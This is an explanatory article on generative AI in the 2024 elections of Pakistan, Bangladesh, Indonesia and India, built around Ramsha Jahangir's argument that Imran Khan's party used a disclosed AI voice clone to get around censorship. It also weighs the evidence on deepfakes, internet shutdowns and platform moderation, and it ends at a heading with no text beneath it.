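# Ramsha Jahangir and Tech Policy Press on generative AI in the 2024 elections of the Global Majority

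## Who Ramsha Jahangir is and what was feared at the start of 2024

Ramsha Jahangir is a Pakistani journalist who writes about technology and human rights. In February 2024, about two weeks after Pakistan's general election, she gave an interview to the editor Justin Hendrix, *Pakistan and the Intersection of Tech & Elections* (2024). She argued that the striking use of artificial intelligence in the campaign was to get around censorship, much more than to deceive voters. Her main example was the Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), the party of former prime minister Imran Khan, which used an AI-generated copy of his voice to give speeches while he was in prison.

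At the start of 2024, more than 50 countries were due to vote that year, including Bangladesh, Pakistan, Indonesia and India. Many researchers and campaigners expected generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a prompt or from examples, to fill those elections with convincing fakes. They worried most about the Global Majority, the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up most of the world's population.

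### Jahangir's career

Jahangir reported for Dawn, Pakistan's leading English-language newspaper, and published investigations in Coda Story and elsewhere. In April 2022, just after Khan lost office, she wrote stories for Dawn about his online following. In one, she reported that nearly half a million users had interacted with him through Twitter's live audio feature. Another covered a hashtag, used in 17 million tweets, against the new "imported" government. She had therefore been watching the party campaign online for about two years when she described the PTI's AI speeches, which is a good reason to take her account seriously.

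She holds a master's degree in journalism from the University of Amsterdam and divides her time between Amsterdam and Karachi. Hendrix (2023) named her a part-time fellow for the coming year in *Announcing the Inaugural Tech Policy Press Fellowship Cohort*. At the time, she led policy and communications at the Global Network Initiative, where technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors work on free expression and privacy. In January 2025 she joined the Tech Policy Press staff full-time as Associate Editor, as Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer (2025) announced in *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows*, and she continued to represent the Global Network Initiative occasionally as a Senior Fellow. A year later she and Hendrix signed the announcement of the next cohort, *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (2026). She is now Deputy Editor.

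Tech Policy Press is a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy. Hendrix and Bryan Jones founded it and, with small donors, funded its early work. It has since relied largely on grants from foundations such as Knight, MacArthur and Ford. It publishes reporting, analysis and opinion, and openly aims "to advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy".

The fellowship began in 2023 with money from Reset, another organisation concerned with technology and democracy. Nearly 900 people applied for seven places. Reporting fellows wrote original articles on subjects they partly chose, while information fellows tracked laws and compared policies across countries. Hendrix said the fellows, who lived on four continents, were following elections in the countries they knew best.

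Jahangir covered Pakistan and the regulation of online platforms. Two colleagues covered India, and Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2024* lists their articles. Vandinika Shukla, a specialist in human rights and technology policy, wrote about AI-generated campaigning in India and the risk that deepfakes pose to women in politics. Amber Sinha, who used to run the Centre for Internet and Society in India, wrote six numbered dispatches on the Indian election and then an article on its lessons. Shukla and Sinha also co-wrote an article on the Indian government's AI advisory. Their articles don't necessarily reflect Jahangir's views on Pakistan.

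Her own list for 2024 has seven pieces:

- By 19 February: *Ensuring Digital Services Act Audits Deliver on Their Promise*, with Jason Pielemeier and Hilary Ross, on the outside audits that a new European Union law requires of platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU.
- 23 February: *Building Trust in the Digital Service Act's Trusted Flaggers*, on the organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must handle first under the same law.
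- 24 February: the interview with Hendrix on Pakistan's election.
- 19 March: *Amid Flurry of Online Safety Laws, the Global Online Safety Regulators Network is Growing*, on cooperation between national regulators.
- 28 May: *More Questions Than Flags*, with Elodie Vialle and Dylan Moses, on trusted flaggers again, 100 days after the European law took full effect.
- 27 June: *From Local Laws to Global Standards?*, on regulators' efforts to bring their rules into line across borders.
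- 10 July: *Pakistan On Verge of Techno-Authoritarian Turn*, on the power of Pakistan's intelligence service to intercept calls and browsing data, and on the government's ban on X, formerly Twitter.

Only the interview deals with AI in an election. Five of the other six pieces concern European and international platform regulation, and the July article is about surveillance and censorship. Jahangir had also just written for Al Jazeera about internet disruptions in Pakistan, and the interview covers these at length before AI.

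Jahangir's argument comes from a few spoken answers about one country, given while the votes were still in dispute. That is little evidence for a general thesis about AI and elections, and she did not present her argument as one. When Hendrix asked whether Pakistan was a counter-narrative to the fear, she preferred to call it "a different perspective". A month earlier, the Islamabad digital rights activist Usama Khilji had made a similar point in The Nation's *In the "Year of Elections," Is AI on the Ballot?* (2024), calling the PTI's cloned speech an effective way of circumventing persecution.

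### Deepfakes, voice clones and cheapfakes

A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The Nation described one from Bangladesh, which voted on 7 January 2024. A Facebook video appeared to show Tarique Rahman, an exiled opposition leader, arguing that his party should keep quiet about the Israeli offensive in Gaza to placate the United States. That position could have ruined him, because more than 90 percent of Bangladeshis are Muslim.

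A voice clone is synthetic speech made from recordings of a particular person to imitate their voice. In January 2024, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage people in New Hampshire from voting in the state's presidential primary. That clone was also a deepfake, since Biden had said nothing of the kind. Khan's clone used the same technique but is less clearly a deepfake. His party told listeners that the voice was AI and said that the words were his, so by the party's account there was no deception.

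Cheapfakes are misleading media that need no AI, only simple editing, false captions or footage taken out of context. In February 2024, Sabhanaz Rashid Diya, founder of the research group Tech Global Institute, published *Political cheap fakes are a blind spot for platforms*. One of her examples was an edited clip of Biden that had reached the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

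Cheapfakes and AI-generated fakes can be hard to tell apart. Diya also counted as a cheapfake a debunked video that Khan released after his arrest, which showed clashes between his supporters and the police. *Election Illusions*, which Ayesha Khalid wrote for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation before the election, describes a video that Khan shared in the same episode, of a woman confronting police, as AI-generated. Diya and Khalid may well have meant the same video. Anyone counting AI fakes has to decide how to classify cases like this, and careful people can disagree.

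### The forecasts

The most widely quoted warning came from the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting in Davos. Its *Global Risks 2024*, published on 10 January 2024, ranked misinformation and disinformation as the top risk for the next two years. A companion article, *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), tied the danger to generative AI, citing deepfake videos, voice cloning and counterfeit websites. The Forum named Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Pakistan among the countries about to vote. India ranked first in the world for exposure to the risk, according to The South First's *India faces highest risk of disinformation in general elections* (2024).

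The Forum based this ranking on a survey of more than 1,400 experts, policy-makers and business leaders in September 2023, before any of these elections, so it measures how worried they were. They ranked false information of every kind first. Harm from AI technologies was a separate item, which the Forum reported in 29th place over two years and sixth over ten. The emphasis on AI came from the Forum's own commentary, and then from headlines such as The Irish Times' *AI-driven misinformation now world's biggest short-term threat, World Economic Forum warns* (2024).

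In Pakistan, the lawyer and campaigner Nighat Dad, founder of the Digital Rights Foundation, took up the Forum's warning within days. She wrote in *The deepfake elections are here* (2024) that deepfakes "can indeed influence the mindset of voters" and eventually affect results. She thought the danger was greatest where many people lack digital literacy and the internet, for them, is only TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. The disclaimer on Khan's cloned speech did not reassure her, because she doubted that the audience could tell synthetic media from real. But she gave no case in which a fake had affected an election, and she wrote that it remained to be seen how observers would measure the effect.

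Context, the news service of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, published *Are social media platforms ready for record elections in 2024?* (2024) in the same week, and Gulf Today reprinted it on 11 January. The article argued that image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion had made convincing fakes cheap to produce. Meanwhile, by the count of the American nonprofit Free Press, Meta, X and Alphabet had laid off more than 40,000 people and rolled back at least 17 policies against hate speech and misinformation. The layoffs included the teams that policed content, but most of the 40,000 clearly did other work. The article also said that new laws elsewhere were taking up the remaining moderators' time. Nuurrianti Jalli of Oklahoma State University added that automated moderation copes badly with local nuance and with languages other than English. Diya expected all of this to fall hardest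 on poorer countries, which already get fewer resources from technology firms.

This is the best-reasoned part of the forecast because it gives a mechanism backed by facts. It supports a prediction that platforms would miss a lot of bad material, but doesn't show how much of that material AI would make.

Sayeed Al-Zaman studies social media at Jahangirnagar University in Bangladesh. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Could TikTok hoaxes tip upcoming South Asian elections?* (2024), he said that, given low digital literacy, deepfakes could be potent political propaganda "if crafted and deployed effectively". According to The Nation, his research found that over 60 percent of people are susceptible to believing online disinformation they see, though that figure is not specific to deepfakes. The magazine itself called Pakistan's electorate "ripe for manipulation" because 60 million people there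 are classified as illiterate. But illiteracy is a poor proxy for believing a fake video, and the article gives no evidence connecting the two.

In his interview with Jahangir, Hendrix described the discussion of AI and elections as "one of fear" and said that he and many Tech Policy Press writers were worried too.

Some people dissented early on, including some who had also raised the alarm. Diya, who had said in January that the platforms were unready, argued in February that they were preparing for the wrong thing. She wrote that voters in the Global Majority were mostly dealing with cheapfakes, while Meta's rule on manipulated media applied only to deepfakes. In Bangladesh's election, according to her, nearly half of the false information involved cheapfakes and less than 2 percent involved deepfakes.

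Shehzadi Rai, the first elected transgender member of Karachi's municipal council, told Khalid that someone had sent her a doctored nude image of herself, which she assumed was made with AI. She feared for her career and her safety if such images spread. In Bangladesh, deepfakes during the campaign showed the opposition politicians Rumin Farhana in a bikini and Nipun Roy in a swimming pool; they kept circulating after fact-checkers had debunked them, as The Christian Science Monitor reported. Such an image can humiliate a candidate or drive her out of politics even if everyone knows it is false, so evidence that voters are hard to fool does not address this fear.

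### Three claims to test

The forecasts about voters combine three claims that can be true or false independently. The simplest is that AI fakes would be common. Researchers can check this by calculating what share of the false items fact-checkers caught during a campaign was made with AI, which is the kind of figure Diya cited for Bangladesh. Fact-checkers never see much of what circulates in private messages, but this method at least measures deepfakes and cheapfakes in the same way.

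A further claim was that people would believe the fakes. Counting fakes cannot settle this, because a clip may reach millions who take it for a joke. Testing it requires experiments or surveys that show people real and fake material and record how they judge it, preferably in the countries where the forecasters expected the most trouble. Jahangir's example shows why belief has to be considered separately. If the PTI's account is right, people could hear Khan's cloned voice, recognise it as AI and still be moved by it.

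The last claim, that fakes would change votes, gave the warnings their force and is much the hardest to establish. Someone who believes a fake about a politician they already detest will probably vote as they would have anyway. To show that a fake affected a result, a researcher would need to know who saw it, how those people would otherwise have voted, and whether enough of them switched or stayed at home to matter. No one making these forecasts in January 2024 had such evidence.

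## Pakistan: a jailed leader's AI voice and a censored campaign

Imran Khan had been in prison for about four months when his party, the PTI, held an online rally on the night of 17 December 2023. The party had few other ways to put him in front of voters because the authorities did not let it hold public rallies and the broadcasting regulator had in effect kept his speeches off television. Channels had to call him the "former PTI Chair" instead of using his name, according to the Commonwealth Observer Group's *Pakistan General Election* (2024). When Khan was in power, broadcasters had also reportedly been unable to name his rival Nawaz Sharif.

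### How the PTI made Khan's speech

Khan sent shorthand notes out through his lawyers, and these became a script in his usual style of speaking. The party's social media team turned the script into audio with a voice-cloning tool from the AI company ElevenLabs. The four-minute message came at the end of a five-hour live stream on Facebook, X and YouTube, according to Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023). The team laid the audio over old footage and photographs of Khan, and put genuine clips of his past speeches before and after it. At intervals, an on-screen label read "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes".

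The label disclosed that the voice was AI-generated but was vague about where the words came from. DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023) reports that the lawyers expanded the notes into a speech, while Dawn did not specify who did. When Hendrix asked whether the party was "puppeting" Khan, Jahangir could only relay the PTI's account that he had written the script in jail or communicated the words through his lawyers. No outsider appears to have checked how much of the speech was his.

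The rally drew more than 4.5 million views across the three platforms. About 1.4 million of them were on YouTube, according to Reuters' *Pakistan's jailed Imran Khan uses AI-crafted speech to lure votes*. These figures don't measure how many of Pakistan's 128 million registered voters heard the speech, because the PTI also has a large following abroad and one person can account for several views.

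People in Pakistan had particular trouble watching. The internet monitoring group NetBlocks recorded seven hours of restrictions on social media that night. The telecommunications regulator said it was investigating and that access looked normal overall, and the caretaker information minister said he had no information.

Jibran Ilyas, the PTI's US-based social media chief, called the cloned speech a way "to get over the suppression". Jahangir reads it the same way, though Ilyas had an obvious interest in presenting it like that. The listeners Dawn quoted were divided. A business manager in Lahore found the voice unconvincing and the grammar strange, and said nothing could replace a real rally. A media worker was glad the party was trying new tools. Neither seems to have mistaken the clone for a recording of Khan, but two people are too few to show how listeners in general understood it.

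### Did the PTI deny using AI?

Jahangir later praised the PTI for being open about its synthetic media, but one sentence in *Pakistan’s Electoral Laboratory Shows the Drawbacks and Incentives of AI Technology* (2024), by the American state-funded broadcaster Voice of America (VOA), could contradict her. VOA reported that Khan and the PTI "initially denied" that AI had created the rally video and that Ilyas later confirmed it had. VOA gave no source for the denial.

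Reports from the time suggest otherwise. The label was on screen during the broadcast, and Ilyas discussed the clone with the news agency AFP within a day. Muscat Daily (2023) reported on 19 December that Shoaib Shaheen, one of Khan's lawyers and a party spokesman, had also told the Anadolu news agency that the speech was AI-generated.

VOA may have confused the video with an essay that The Economist published under Khan's name, for which the PTI did deny using AI. On 8 January 2024, Khan told journalists at his trial in jail that AI had written the essay from points he had dictated, Dawn reported. The PTI contradicted him the next day. Khan had "verbally dictated" the article, according to Asia News Network's *Article published in The Economist authored by Imran, not compiled using AI* (2024), and the party's statement, in The Express Tribune's *Imran’s essay not AI-generated, clarifies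 PTI* (2024), ruled out any use of AI.

VOA's sentence is therefore poor evidence that the party was not open about the rally. The essay is slightly better evidence of a lack of openness, because Khan and his party gave opposite accounts of it within a day and readers could not tell which was right. During the protests of May 2023, Khan also shared the picture of a woman confronting police, which its creator later confirmed he had made with Midjourney. Heinmaa and Schaible (2025), in *Safeguarding Democracy*, a report for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, write that the PTI did not always label its use of AI. One of the two articles they cite for this is about fake images from those protests. Jahangir's praise fits Khan's cloned speeches, but it would be too generous as a description of everything he and his party shared.

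### January 2024: 36 attempts and repeated blackouts

Jahangir had reported on the technique before the vote, in a 16 January Dawn article about AI in the campaign that Heinmaa and Schaible list under her name. Ilyas told her the team needed 36 attempts in Urdu to reach 65 percent accuracy in diction. He did not explain how they measured this. He presented the imperfect diction as a safeguard that let people tell the voice wasn't real.

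Other parties also experimented with AI. Muzakir Ijaz, who led digital strategy for Sharif's party, the PML-N, said the party had used it to make content for Sharif's return to Pakistan in October 2023. He found AI useful for images but still weak in Urdu. He had also brought in 30 digital media professionals for the campaign.

In the same article, Nighat Dad repeated her doubt that voters with little digital literacy could tell synthetic media from real. Ilyas answered that the clone was bad enough to notice, but a better clone would remove that reassurance. The label is a stronger answer, though it works only for people who see and understand it, and anyone who cuts a short clip from the speech can leave it out. Neither Dad nor Ilyas offered a survey of what viewers had understood. The closest evidence came from Amber Rahim Shamsi, who runs a journalism centre in Karachi. Her team held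 workshops for 800 students at 13 universities and found that they still could not distinguish fact from propaganda. The workshops did not test cloned voices, but if university students struggle to recognise propaganda, Dad's worry about less educated voters is reasonable.

The Commonwealth Observer Group noted that NetBlocks recorded further disruptions on 7 January, when the PTI launched its manifesto, and on 20 January, during another of its online events. The Pakistani watchdog Bytes 4 All counted four in January, each lasting hours and each during a PTI live stream. The government blamed "technical difficulties", which is hard to believe because the disruptions kept coinciding with one party's events. They look much more like internet shutdowns, which are deliberate cuts or slowdowns of internet access, mobile service or particular platforms, usually ordered by governments. Freedom House,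 an American organisation that monitors political freedom, attributed the restrictions to the government without qualification. OONI's *Pakistan blocked PTI political party sites and investigative news platform* also presented measurements showing that users could not reach the PTI's websites or Fact Focus, an investigative news site, in the run-up to the vote.

A few days before polling, Jahangir told AFP that the PTI had always found ways to innovate, citing its apps, its online speeches and a rally on TikTok, which she called unprecedented for Pakistan. She said the government's censorship had little effect on the party's popularity because the PTI was nimble enough to keep reaching its voters. The Daily Star article that carried her remarks, *PTI navigates blackouts to keep campaign alive*, also quoted an 18-year-old in Rawalpindi who said he would still vote for Khan if the authorities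 banned YouTube and TikTok. Censorship may also have had little effect because some voters, like him, had already made up their minds and did not need the party to reach them.

### The fake boycott call and the vote

Late on 7 February, the day before the election, several accounts on X posted a recording in which Khan seemed to call for a boycott. The PTI's official account soon declared it fake. Experts examined it for Logically Facts' *Imran Khan's PTI to boycott polls?* (2024). Tanmay Srivastava, a specialist in audio forensics, heard a flat intonation, mechanical "s" and "t" sounds, and white noise that someone had probably added afterwards to make the clip seem genuine. A team under Mayank Vatsa at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur ran four detection models on the audio and concluded with high confidence that it was AI-generated.

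This was a deepfake in the full sense, and one of several. VOA's *Deepfakes, Internet Access Cuts Make Election Coverage Hard, Journalists Say* (2024) also lists false boycott announcements attributed to Basharat Raja, a former law minister of Punjab, and Rehana Dar, a candidate in Sialkot. The Commonwealth Observer Group named another deepfake, of the PTI's senior vice president. Global Voices (2024) reported that some of the fakes showed PML-N candidates, but the named cases all targeted Khan's supporters and would have worked by keeping them at home.

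VOA counted more than 175,000 views of the fake Khan clip, far fewer than the 4.5 million for the December rally. The clip is still the best counterexample to Ilyas's claim, three weeks earlier, that people could tell. The PTI's own speeches may have helped the forgers by getting supporters used to hearing from a man in prison through audio clips on social media. That is a guess, and the opposite is also possible, because supporters who knew the party's label might have distrusted a recording without it.

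On the morning of the vote, the Interior Ministry suspended mobile service across the country. It cited terrorism, and the threat was real, as two bombings in Balochistan had killed at least 28 people the day before. But a court in Sindh had ordered the authorities to keep the internet running. Voters normally find their polling station by texting their identity number to 8300, and Global Voices reported that many could not do so. The shutdown also stopped polling staff from sending results digitally, which the Commonwealth Observer Group judged to have significantly reduced the transparency of the count. Deepfakes had spread hours earlier, and one journalist told VOA that the shutdown made them harder to debunk.

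PTI-backed candidates won the largest bloc of seats, though not a majority, and their rivals formed a coalition government. The boycott fakes clearly did not keep Khan's supporters away in large numbers. They may still have reduced some candidates' votes, but nobody measured this. The freelance journalist Asad Toor told VOA that Khan's appeals through AI videos brought out PTI voters and "turned the tide". He had no measurement either, and voters had other reasons to turn out for Khan, including the inflation and repression that Jahangir described. The Commonwealth Observer Group concluded that the effect of deepfakes on voting intentions was unclear. It suspected that single videos change few votes and was more concerned about the combined effect of many kinds of false information over a long period.

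On 9 February Khan's cloned voice gave a victory speech claiming that the party had won "with a two-thirds majority" (Sloan, 2024, *Things are absolutely bonkers in Pakistan right now*, Fortune). The official results gave his side far less than that. The PTI said that officials had rigged them, and the Commonwealth Observer Group found discrepancies between polling-station and constituency forms that may have put some of the wrong candidates in parliament. The claim was therefore disputed, and an AI label could not help anyone decide whether to believe it, because a label shows only that the voice is synthetic.

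### Jahangir's argument in the February interview

Two weeks later, Jahangir told Hendrix that in Pakistan AI was "not actually disinformation overly". She said a stand-in for Khan suited the PTI because its politics revolved around him. She also called the party "very responsible" because it stated prominently that the audio was synthetic.

Pakistani parties spend less on political advertising than Indian ones, and she also said that people in other parties had told her AI helped them campaign without many resources. They used it to make posters and wrote social media posts with ChatGPT. These uses have had less attention than Khan's AI voice, but they are probably more common, and most of them don't involve deception.

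She qualified all of this with "if it's used responsibly", and acknowledged that many Pakistanis are not digitally literate and that there had been deepfakes of Khan. She was not ignoring Dad's objection, which she had published herself in January. But she gave the deepfakes only a sentence or two and did not mention the boycott call that had circulated on the eve of the vote. Her argument is convincing about what the PTI did with Khan's voice, but much weaker as a comparison of honest and deceptive uses across the whole campaign, because she had no count of either.

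Her other example was a chatbot linked to Khan's Facebook page. Supporters could ask it where to vote, and after the election it told them how many votes each candidate had received at their polling station. The Commonwealth Observer Group described a PTI chatbot that told supporters the symbol of the party's preferred candidate. Supporters needed this information because the election commission had denied the PTI its usual symbol, a cricket bat, and its candidates had to stand as independents under their own symbols. The observers said the tool used AI and understood it to be popular. Hendrix and Jahangir did not specify how the chatbot they discussed worked. Voters whose only connection was a mobile phone could not use either function on polling day.

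### The Digital Rights Foundation's 225 posts

Dad's organisation, the Digital Rights Foundation, studied harmful material on TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X from November 2023 to March 2024. Its researchers classed 163 of the 225 posts they analysed as gendered disinformation, according to *DRF’s report records rampant harmful content spread on platforms* (2024). The PML-N was the target of 76 gendered posts, most of them about Maryam Nawaz, Sharif's daughter and a party leader. Another 61 targeted the PTI. At least 47 posts attacked journalists covering the election, some with threats of physical assault.

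The Digital Rights Foundation's press release, *DRF highlights disinformation on platforms during 2024 elections in new report* (2024), does not explain how the researchers found the posts. It calls them 225 documented "instances", so the researchers evidently collected material that they already considered harmful, and the study can't show what share of election posts was false or abusive. It also can't show how much was AI-generated, because the foundation grouped generative AI with hate speech and several kinds of false information among the remaining 62 posts, and the deepfake visuals of women it reported may fall under gendered disinformation. The study does show that abuse of women was easy to find, whether or not AI was used to make it. The fear that Shehzadi Rai described before the election was well founded, and Jahangir's account of AI in the campaign leaves it out.

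Meta and TikTok had announced preparations for the vote, as part of platforms' pledges for elections around the world. Meta set up a dedicated team and worked with fact-checkers from AFP and the Pakistani organisation Soch Fact Check, while TikTok said it would remove some content and label other posts as potentially false. The Commonwealth Observer Group could not find the information it needed to judge whether either company's efforts worked. The Digital Rights Foundation judged the platforms' rules adequate but found that they were enforced inconsistently, and less well than in richer countries. The foundation is an advocacy group with a long-standing interest in that conclusion, and its press release omits how many of the 225 posts the companies removed. The companies could easily have answered the criticism by publishing their own figures.

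According to the foundation, the major parties spent 54 million rupees, about $190,000, on Facebook and Instagram advertising. Only Meta disclosed such spending. As Jahangir had said, that is very little for a country of Pakistan's size. But the PTI, which made the most inventive use of AI, was also the largest spender, with 25 million rupees, while the PML-N spent less than 1 million. The PTI also had skilled volunteers in several countries, as Jahangir pointed out. A small party without these resources could save money on posters with AI, but it might not have managed 36 attempts at a cloned speech.

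### The block on X and the July article

X became inaccessible in Pakistan on 17 February, nine days after the vote. The disruption was in its fourth day when Jahangir spoke to Hendrix. She said that PTI supporters had been using X to mobilise and to publish evidence of rigging, and that the websites where they collected electoral data were also blocked. Neither the government nor the platforms had commented. Hendrix read out the opening of Jahangir's Al Jazeera article, in which she calls Pakistan's internet "a battleground". She wanted access restored first, and then an official explanation from the government of what it had done.

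Officials took months to explain the ban on X. In July, Jahangir reported that the Interior Ministry had told the Sindh High Court it would keep the ban because X threatened "peace and national security" by spreading misinformation and inciting violence. The ministry relied on rules for blocking unlawful content that were being challenged in court. It was using the fear of false information that had dominated forecasts in January to defend blocking the network where the opposition had published its evidence against the count. Some of what circulated on X was certainly false, including the boycott audio, but the nationwide ban also cut off access to the PTI account that had exposed that audio.

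The same article describes the intelligence service's interception system, which came to light in a court case about leaked phone conversations, including some of Khan's and his wife's. The court estimated that the system could cover more than 4 million people at a time, and found that no agency had ever sought a warrant under the 2013 law that is supposed to govern such monitoring. The system also collects encrypted messages, although the authorities would have to ask companies such as WhatsApp to decrypt them. Jahangir was concerned that the state could listen without a judge's permission and block a platform without a clear legal basis. She did not discuss AI here, but a voice clone does not protect against either.

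Jahangir wanted specific criteria for removing content, with courts overseeing the decisions, rather than an end to platform regulation. The government sought looser criteria. It cited its earlier ban on TikTok as a precedent for X, and said it had lifted that ban once TikTok signed a memorandum agreeing to comply with Pakistani law. She objected that the authorities expected companies to prohibit broad, ill-defined categories of speech, such as anything that violates "religious, cultural, or ethnic sensitivities".

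## Indonesia and India: AI campaigning and the platforms' rules

Indonesia voted on 14 February 2024, six days after Pakistan. The most visible use of AI was by the front-runner, Prabowo Subianto, who had no trouble reaching voters. Prabowo, the defence minister and a former special forces commander with a record of alleged human rights abuses, had lost two presidential elections as a fiery nationalist. This time his campaign used the image generator Midjourney to present him as a chubby-cheeked cartoon who made finger hearts and cradled his cat. Lamb, Potkin and Teresia (2024), in *Generative AI faces major test as Indonesia holds largest election*, found the cartoon on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers across the country. It also featured prominently in TikTok posts tagged with his name, which had some 19 billion views. A 19-year-old shopkeeper told them she would vote for him mainly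 because he was "gemoy", slang for cute and cuddly.

The cartoon was open campaign material, since nobody could mistake it for a photograph, but it may have helped voters forget Prabowo's past. In *Lessons from Indonesia's 2024 election*, Rezwan reports that Afifah Fitriyani, a youth activist, said many people, including her friends, had chosen candidates by their online image and not their record. Prabowo won by a landslide, but his running mate was the sitting president's son, and nobody has separated the cartoon's effect from advantages like that.

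Golkar, the party that the dictator Suharto founded, used an AI-generated likeness of him in its campaign. In early January its deputy chairman, Erwin Aksa, posted a video in which a lifelike Suharto, who died in 2008, asked Indonesians to elect Golkar's candidates. It had at least 4.5 million views, according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. O'Brien and Swenson (2024) reported in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* that the post on X disclosed that the video was made with AI. The deepfake was therefore probably not an attempt to deceive, although a later survey found that some people believed it. Critics on X mostly objected to making a dead man endorse candidates, an objection that an AI label does not address.

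Another clip showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic that he never gave, which could make him more credible to Muslim voters. In a separate audio clip, the party chairman Surya Paloh seemed to scold Anies Baswedan, one of Prabowo's two rivals. Nuurrianti Jalli and Maria Monica Wihardja, writing in Fulcrum's *Election Integrity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, classed the audio as intended to deceive voters and damage Anies. They were less explicit about the Arabic speech, but it was deceptive too, since it could impress voters only if they thought Prabowo had really spoken Arabic. They did not identify who made either clip, and a supporter could have made the Arabic one without the campaign's help.

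RSIS's *AI and Elections* (2024), a commentary from a Singapore research school, called the election commission's stance "hands-off" and said it left voters to separate fact from fakery themselves. The commission's rules for online campaigning banned hate speech, defamation and false information, and on paper they covered the Anies audio. They did not require a disclaimer on AI material, although a researcher at the Association for Elections and Democracy told BenarNews that her group had proposed one. The communications ministry circulated a letter on AI ethics in December, but it was only advisory. In January the separate election supervisory agency agreed on a code of ethics for social media campaigning with 18 parties and the presidential campaign teams.

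None of these uses resembles Jahangir's example of a party getting around censorship. Indonesians did complain of censorship, especially over *Dirty Vote*, a documentary released a few days before the vote that alleged election fraud. Activists told Rezwan that they couldn't find it through YouTube's search, while YouTube said its systems were working normally. The activists shared direct links and copies on a private drive, which did not require AI.

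### India's campaign

India voted in seven phases between April and June 2024, with more than 900 million people registered. Two graduate students at the University of British Columbia, Gupta and Mathews (2024), wrote the broadest of Tech Policy Press's articles about the election, *India’s Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections*. It divides the uses of generative AI into beneficial, harmful and unclear.

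Gupta and Mathews counted both translation and personalised WhatsApp videos as beneficial. Bhashini, a government AI tool, translated Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speeches into other Indian languages for voters who do not speak Hindi. In Rajasthan, volunteers for Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) received videos that used a voice clone and lip-matching software to make a party leader seem to address each of them by name. Calling these videos beneficial is generous, because much of their effect depends on volunteers believing, wrongly, that the leader recorded a personal greeting. A label would help, but Gupta and Mathews do not say whether the videos had one.

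The harmful cases they cite include fake clips in which the Bollywood actors Ranveer Singh and Aamir Khan criticised Modi and endorsed the opposition Congress party. Both actors filed complaints, but by September there was no official news of either complaint. While the election was still going on, another clip used a clone of the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi's voice to show him being sworn in as prime minister. An AI expert said he had refused requests from politicians for fabricated gaffes by opponents and for obviously fake videos of their own candidates, which they could use to discredit genuine footage.

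AI recreations of dead politicians were among the unclear cases. M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister of Tamil Nadu who died in 2018, appeared by video at a party conference and a book launch. The party of his late rival J. Jayalalithaa posted a clip of her recreated voice asking voters to support her successor. Gupta and Mathews objected that the dead cannot consent and that such clips exploit voters' emotions. Satire was also hard to classify. When a synthetic video of Modi dancing went viral, he joked that AI had improved his dancing. Six months earlier, he had warned about deepfakes after seeing a video of himself performing a traditional dance. According to Waghre's *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India* (2026), that earlier video was genuine footage of a lookalike.

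For *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India*, Vandinika Shukla (2024) interviewed the people who sold this material. One of them, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, a 31-year-old college dropout, ran a nine-person company in a small town in Rajasthan. He told her that a face-swap video that once took him seven days now took less than three minutes and cost under $5. He was more worried about AI phone calls, in which a synthetic local politician asks voters about their problems and responds. He showed Shukla a sample of the product and called these calls "a hundred times more dangerous than deepfakes". Jadoun and two other start-ups had pledged not to make harmful content, but the pledge did not bind their competitors.

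Shukla cites one estimate that Indian parties would spend over $50 million on AI-generated material and a forecast of $16 billion for the whole election, which would put AI at roughly 0.3 percent of the spending. At under $5 a video, that could pay for a great deal of content. Much of this content travelled through WhatsApp groups and regional-language apps with little or no moderation, where Shukla thought disclaimers did little to slow emotional clips that people received from someone they trusted.

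Shukla's earlier article, *Deepfakes and Elections* (2024), examined the risk to women in politics. She cited a study by the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports democracy abroad, which tracked politically active women on Twitter in Kenya, Colombia and Indonesia before and after online attacks. The study found "strong evidence" that abuse made them less willing to keep engaging. It covered abuse in general, and Shukla gave no Indian case, so her warning is reasoned but is not evidence about India's election. She proposed training election observers to record such attacks, which would at least produce some data. A year later, Cardona's *Protecting Global Democracy in the Digital Age*, written for the industry-backed Partnership on AI, named sexual deepfakes of women candidates as one of the main harms of generative AI in the 2024 elections worldwide. His clearest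 example was from Brazil.

When the results were in, Amber Sinha drew five lessons. In Sinha (2024), in *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy*, he wrote that generative AI "was not a major issue" and that there was overwhelming agreement on this. His other lessons concerned older technology:

- Parties had built extensive digital infrastructure, including apps, WhatsApp groups and personalised calling, with little regulation.
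- Independent journalists and influencers on YouTube had countered the largely pro-government coverage on television and in print.
- The rules for online political advertising were inadequate.
- Public electoral rolls exposed names and addresses from which campaigns could infer a voter's caste or religion.

Sinha also argued that recommendation algorithms mattered more than synthetic content. He may well be right, but he did not measure their effect on this election and relied on earlier findings that they steer people towards extreme material. His point about YouTube is closer to Jahangir's argument than any of the Indian AI cases are. People in both India and Pakistan used the internet to get past media that favoured those in power, but Indians mostly did so by appearing on camera themselves.

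### What the companies promised

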